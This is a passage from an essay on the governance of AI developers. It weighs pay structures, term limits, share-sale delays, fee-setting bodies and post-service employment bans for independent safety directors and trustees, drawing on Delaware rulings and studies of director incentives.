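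The presumption has one advantage for recruitment. Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, say it should reassure directors, who can expect fewer challenges over minor business ties. They work at Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represents Anthropic on its prospectus. Candidates from the small field of AI research have many such ties, and some might otherwise refuse a seat. But courts will also catch fewer of the ties that matter, so a developer that wants stricter independence has to write its own rules.

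### What the remedies would cost

Paying safety directors only in cash rather than stock would remove the $32,500 loss in the example, but not the pressure to be reappointed. It would probably help attract academics and former officials, who need income they can spend and may not want shares. It would put off candidates who hope for gains like those at Dell, and some investors would object to directors who do not share their losses.

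Cash pay does not reward a director for vigilance. In *Rewarding Outside Directors*, Hamdani and Kraakman (2006) proposed rewards that would, which they thought could motivate directors as well as the threat of liability for negligence does, at a much lower cost. They argued that stock pay cannot provide this incentive. At an AI developer, the difficulty would be finding someone to judge vigilance. Letting managers decide who earned the bonus would make the problem worse.

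A director who serves one six-year term and cannot be reappointed has no need to please anyone to win another term. The term would also protect directors during their first two years, when Yermack found departures most closely linked to poor results. A five-member body with six-year terms would need fewer than one new member a year if everyone stayed. But Anthropic's former trustees served about 17 months on average, often leaving because of another job, and a longer term would not have kept them. Some candidates would refuse to commit that far ahead. Technical knowledge of AI also dates quickly, so a company could be left with a specialist whose expertise was outdated but whom it could dismiss only for misconduct. A four-year term would be a sensible compromise.

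If directors cannot sell their shares until a year or two after leaving, a brief fall in the price during a safety delay costs them little. They also share the loss if a hidden fault causes an accident later. But their holdings grow each year, so a lasting fall in the price would cost them more the longer they serve. Six yearly awards of $325,000 would be worth $1.95 million at a constant share price, and a lasting 10% fall would then cost $195,000, nearly twice the $100,000 yearly cash retainer. Tax is also an obstacle for candidates without savings. At a combined rate of 40%, a director would owe $130,000 on each award when it was delivered, which is more than the retainer. The company would have to let directors sell enough shares to pay the tax.

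Australian companies that keep the default legal rule set directors' pay by company resolution, according to *Directors' fees*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors. Tesla's settlement requires shareholders unaffiliated with the company's insiders to approve directors' pay, and the Court of Chancery treated that vote as binding. Shareholder votes prevent directors from overpaying themselves, but shareholders angry about a delayed model could use them to punish a safety committee.

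A body with no stake in the share price would be a better choice to set directors' fees. Anthropic's trustees could set them for the directors on its safety and risk committee, for example, although someone else would still have to set the trustees' own fees. DeepMind Health avoided much of this problem by copying the fee that the National Health Service paid its non-executive directors. But with a fixed scale, the company cannot easily offer more to a scarce specialist, who may have better-paid work elsewhere.

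**A ban on later employment.** Only seven of the 734 directors in Yermack's study, about 1%, became officers of the company, so a ban would have had little effect on most of those boards. The moves of Fidji Simo and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from oversight to management suggest that the prospect of a job matters more at AI developers. A two-year ban would hardly affect retired executives, but it would matter to mid-career researchers because only a few companies do the work they know best. A ban could therefore push boards even further towards retired executives.

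Limiting the ban to the company the person oversaw would reduce this cost. The company could also pay former directors during the waiting period. For an Anthropic trustee, two years at the current fee would come to $800,000, a trivial sum for the company. The payment would have to be automatic, because directors who needed managers to approve it would have another reason to please them.
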